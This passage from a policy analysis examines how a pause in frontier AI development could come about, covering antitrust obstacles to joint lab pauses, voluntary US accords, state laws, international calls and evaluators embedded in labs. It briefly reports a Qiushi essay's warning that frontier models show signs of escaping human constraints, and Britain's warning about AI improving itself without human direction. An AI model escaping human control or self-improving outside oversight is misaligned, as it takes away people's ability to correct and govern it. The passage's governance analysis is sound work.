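佘 makes the sharper accusation that American labs called for a brake on frontier AI while releasing new frontier models. In September and October, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon. The timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because the labs had probably trained at least some of these models before the September calls, and pacing as Amodei describes it allows new releases. But the releases show that publicly agreeing to go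 slower had little visible effect on what the labs sold over the following weeks.

Other evidence suggests that voluntary steps can lead to wider ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September. By November, as he pointed out, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and AI companies, had advocated similar steps across the industry. The Accord is also voluntary, so the practice has spread without yet becoming law.

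Calls for binding rules also grew louder while labs were limiting themselves. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in the same essay that asked for legislation, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared safety standards that day, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). This suggests the labs didn't intend their voluntary limits to reduce demand for regulation. Demand might still have grown faster without those limits, since the summer's break-ins gave everyone a reason to ask for it.

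Mowshowitz has a different worry about leading by example. Amodei's "race to the top" works best for the company in front, so Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, and rivals copy the racing as well as the safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade because even the best of these practices are badly inadequate. Someone who thought the practices were nearly good enough could reasonably accept that trade.

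A lab can reduce the risk that its own limit will displace a law by saying plainly how far that limit falls short. Amodei did some of this when he called the 14-day wait a "first small step" and recommended a much longer one for everyone. Legislators then have less excuse to treat two weeks as enough.

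## Who could bring a pause about

Labs that want to slow down together may need a government's help even to agree to do so, as Amodei noted in September. The obstacle is antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing not to compete. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is the form of safety cooperation most likely to violate it.

### Why a joint pause could be illegal

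The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Labs that agreed to pause together would be promising their rivals not to build or sell new products for a while. If a judge treated that promise as a limit on output, the labs' reasons for it would not matter.

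The law applies only if there is an agreement. A lab that pauses on its own has not made one, so Anthropic's delayed training run and OpenAI's two pauses should raise little legal concern. Irving's proposal, in which one lab pauses and waits to see who follows, also looks fairly safe, at least until the labs start discussing terms.

Felstead uses Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, to show how much the legal risk depends on the design. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, even under public pressure. It is much higher if the labs sign a formal agreement. In a middle version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells the labs when to pause. That is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

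Written triggers, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective but also easier to attack in court, because they would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what it said. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but labs would have little reason to trust it.

Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended an ethical code that banned competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, and that an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own case.

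Felstead thinks a court could treat AI differently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. That difference seems real, since someone who wanted a safe bridge could pay more for a careful engineer, but nobody can pay to be safe from a model that someone else is building. Still, a lab's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled on this. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

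This legal risk could break the agreement between labs A and B in the earlier example, where each lab got 8 from slowing down together and 4 from an open race. Suppose each lab thinks a joint pause carries a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit, and scores that loss at 15. The pause is then worth 8 − 0.3 × 15, or 3.5, so both labs race, even if each can see everything the other does. A joint pause is worthwhile only if the chance of losing in court, multiplied by the size of the loss, is less than 4. Better verification may even add to the legal risk by making the agreement easier to prove.

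### How to make an agreement lawful

The simplest solution is a law. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when its models crossed a certain threshold, the labs would not need to agree among themselves. Felstead also considers this the least likely solution in the near term, and in June saw no sign that such a law was coming. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work the same way, because the law would require each lab to wait.

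Labs can lobby together for such a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prevent competitors from jointly asking for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition. So Anthropic and OpenAI probably took little legal risk by endorsing *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the government to act.

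The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, could also issue guidance. By June they had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents had asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. That would only partly reassure labs, because the guidelines would not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

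Labs that agreed to pause at a president's request could still face antitrust liability unless Congress had authorised the arrangement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had known about their price-fixing scheme and tacitly approved it.

Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI labs, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. Anyone who suspects that Anthropic wants a pause to protect its lead has reason to share that concern. A narrower exemption could cover only temporary pauses that follow a failed outside test and whose terms the government has seen.

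### What American policy allows

Federal policy on frontier models is mostly voluntary. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the June executive order, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Officials use a classified process to decide which models the order covers. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approvals, and the only purpose it states for early access is to identify covered models. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, is only consulted, though the centre has its own testing agreements with five developers.

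Giving officials access to a model 30 days before release is late if the worry is self-improvement. The lab in the earlier example finished Heron in April and released it in July. Under the order, officials would first see Heron in June, after it had spent two months helping to build its successor, and they could not make the lab stop.

The government can be much more forceful when it wants to be, as it showed in June, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But export controls are a poor way to stop a lab's research, because the lab's American staff can continue it.

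The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is also voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

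The accord set no dates at first. On 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December each company is due to have a team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) adds that the companies will also publish a plan by then for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Minimum internal controls are due by the end of January, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that dates for board reviews also fall in that month. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

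Auditors who can read a lab's logs could still help with a pause by checking whether the lab is keeping to a waiting period, which is one of the hardest things for outsiders to establish. But each company hires its own auditor, so Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the labs applies here. An auditor can also report that a lab's controls are inadequate but can't stop a training run.

State laws are binding. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That maximum is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised from investors in November. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls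 the Illinois law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

None of these federal or state measures lets officials stop a training run or forbid a lab to use its own model.

| Measure | Main requirements | The closest it comes to limiting training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Nothing compulsory | Officials may see a model up to 30 days before release |
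| White House accord | Monitoring teams, auditors, internal controls and board oversight, all voluntary | An auditor may criticise how a lab uses its models |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | The state hears quickly about a serious incident |
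| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's law, plus annual audits from 2028 | An independent auditor examines each large developer |

California's reports on internal use are the most relevant to self-improvement, because that is where self-improvement happens. A state could also go beyond reports and impose a waiting period. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a waiting period there could cover much of American frontier AI development without any action by Congress. But the labs might move the affected research to another state, and they or the federal government could challenge the law in court.

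### What other governments have asked for

On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The statement does not mention self-improvement or call for a pause.

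Its last request comes closest to preparing a pause. The leaders ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Anthropic's offer to pause with other labs lacks an agreed trigger and someone to judge disputes, both of which the institution might eventually provide. As described, though, it could only bring governments together to start negotiating after a model had crossed a threshold. By the earlier formula, a trigger is much less likely to work if stopping takes a long time.

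The signatories also control little of the hardware. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Even if every other country halted its frontier training, the race would hardly slow down.

Other countries have some indirect power. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to shut AI companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, also asks for licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Losing several large markets would hurt a lab that depends on sales, but it would hurt less if the lab kept its best model for its own research,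 which is the case that matters most here.

Threatening the supply of chips might work better. Chipmakers need ASML's machines to make the most advanced chips, and ASML is based in the Netherlands, which signed the statement. Restricting those machines would slow the growth of compute, which would also make a pause easier to keep, but it would do little about the chips labs already have. The leaders threaten neither kind of restriction in their statement.

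The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its supporters promised to check whether the strongest models have dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, 2026). The Call sets no common limit on risk, so signatories have not promised to stop if their models fail a test.

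The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders in September. On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within 12 months. In Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, the Finnish transport ministry gives a milder summary, saying that countries should develop AI in a well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly. A framework could include powers to pause, but governments would have to agree to include them.

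A year would be very fast for a treaty, and the UN is not set up to move that fast. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 members, first met in July 2026 and has no mandate to meet after its next session in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel does not recommend policies, because its chairs think that would politicise its evidence. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

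Many governments also have priorities other than safety. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the July meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. A country that has barely begun to benefit from AI has good reason to be wary of a pause that two rich countries design. Such a country might be easier to persuade if the pause left existing models on sale and came with help to use them.

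Britain's proposal is the most direct about self-improvement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

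Burnham wants nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, though he did not propose a pause. A strict reading of that principle would rule out full self-improvement, which needs no human involvement, but would still let AI agents do most of the research as long as a person remained in charge. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the agreement.

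None of these initiatives goes as far as Türk, the UN human rights chief, who in September asked for limits on self-improvement itself.

### The United States and China

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member, and the United States and China both have a veto there. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the council on 23 September. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. But that week Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

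The administration's other statements are consistent with that. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth. A presidential memorandum that month ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. But the September accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so the administration has left itself room to be stricter.

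China wants an international AI organisation that it would help to lead. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. By August 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. China's economic planning agency also published a plan for cooperation in eight areas, one of which is security governance.

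Chinese official warnings about AI became stronger in November. The planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems' whole life cycle, according to 凤凰网. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and warning about American models also suits China's interests. But if Chinese leaders believe the warning, they should see an open race as very bad for China, which would make a verified slowdown easier to negotiate.

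China and the United States agree mainly on domestic policy. Both want to develop AI quickly and spread its use, and both now ask their own companies for some safety measures. They disagree about international rules. China is promoting a new organisation while the United States rejects global governance, and neither position includes a pause.

The American position may leave room for a deal with China alone. The United States has signed nuclear arms agreements with Moscow without handing control of its weapons to an international body, and it could treat AI the same way. The two governments could most easily start with something they both already ask of companies, such as reporting serious incidents. Scher and colleagues' path to a treaty also begins with small steps between the two governments, long before anyone stops training.

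### Inspectors inside the labs

AI labs have begun to adopt Amodei's September proposal to put outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, without waiting for any government to act. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

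No law requires a lab to admit these evaluators, and they can't penalise it, so they still lack what Karpf thinks makes bank supervisors effective. If Congress gave the government the blocking power that Amodei wants, officials could act on what evaluators found. Without that power, an evaluator who finds a lab breaking its own waiting period can only tell the lab and, if the information isn't redacted, the public.

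METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is close to being the shared auditor in Felstead's middle version of a pause. As long as METR only reports what it finds, neither lab is limiting its output at the other's request. If both labs promised to stop training whenever METR told them to, the pause would be much more credible but also much harder to defend legally.
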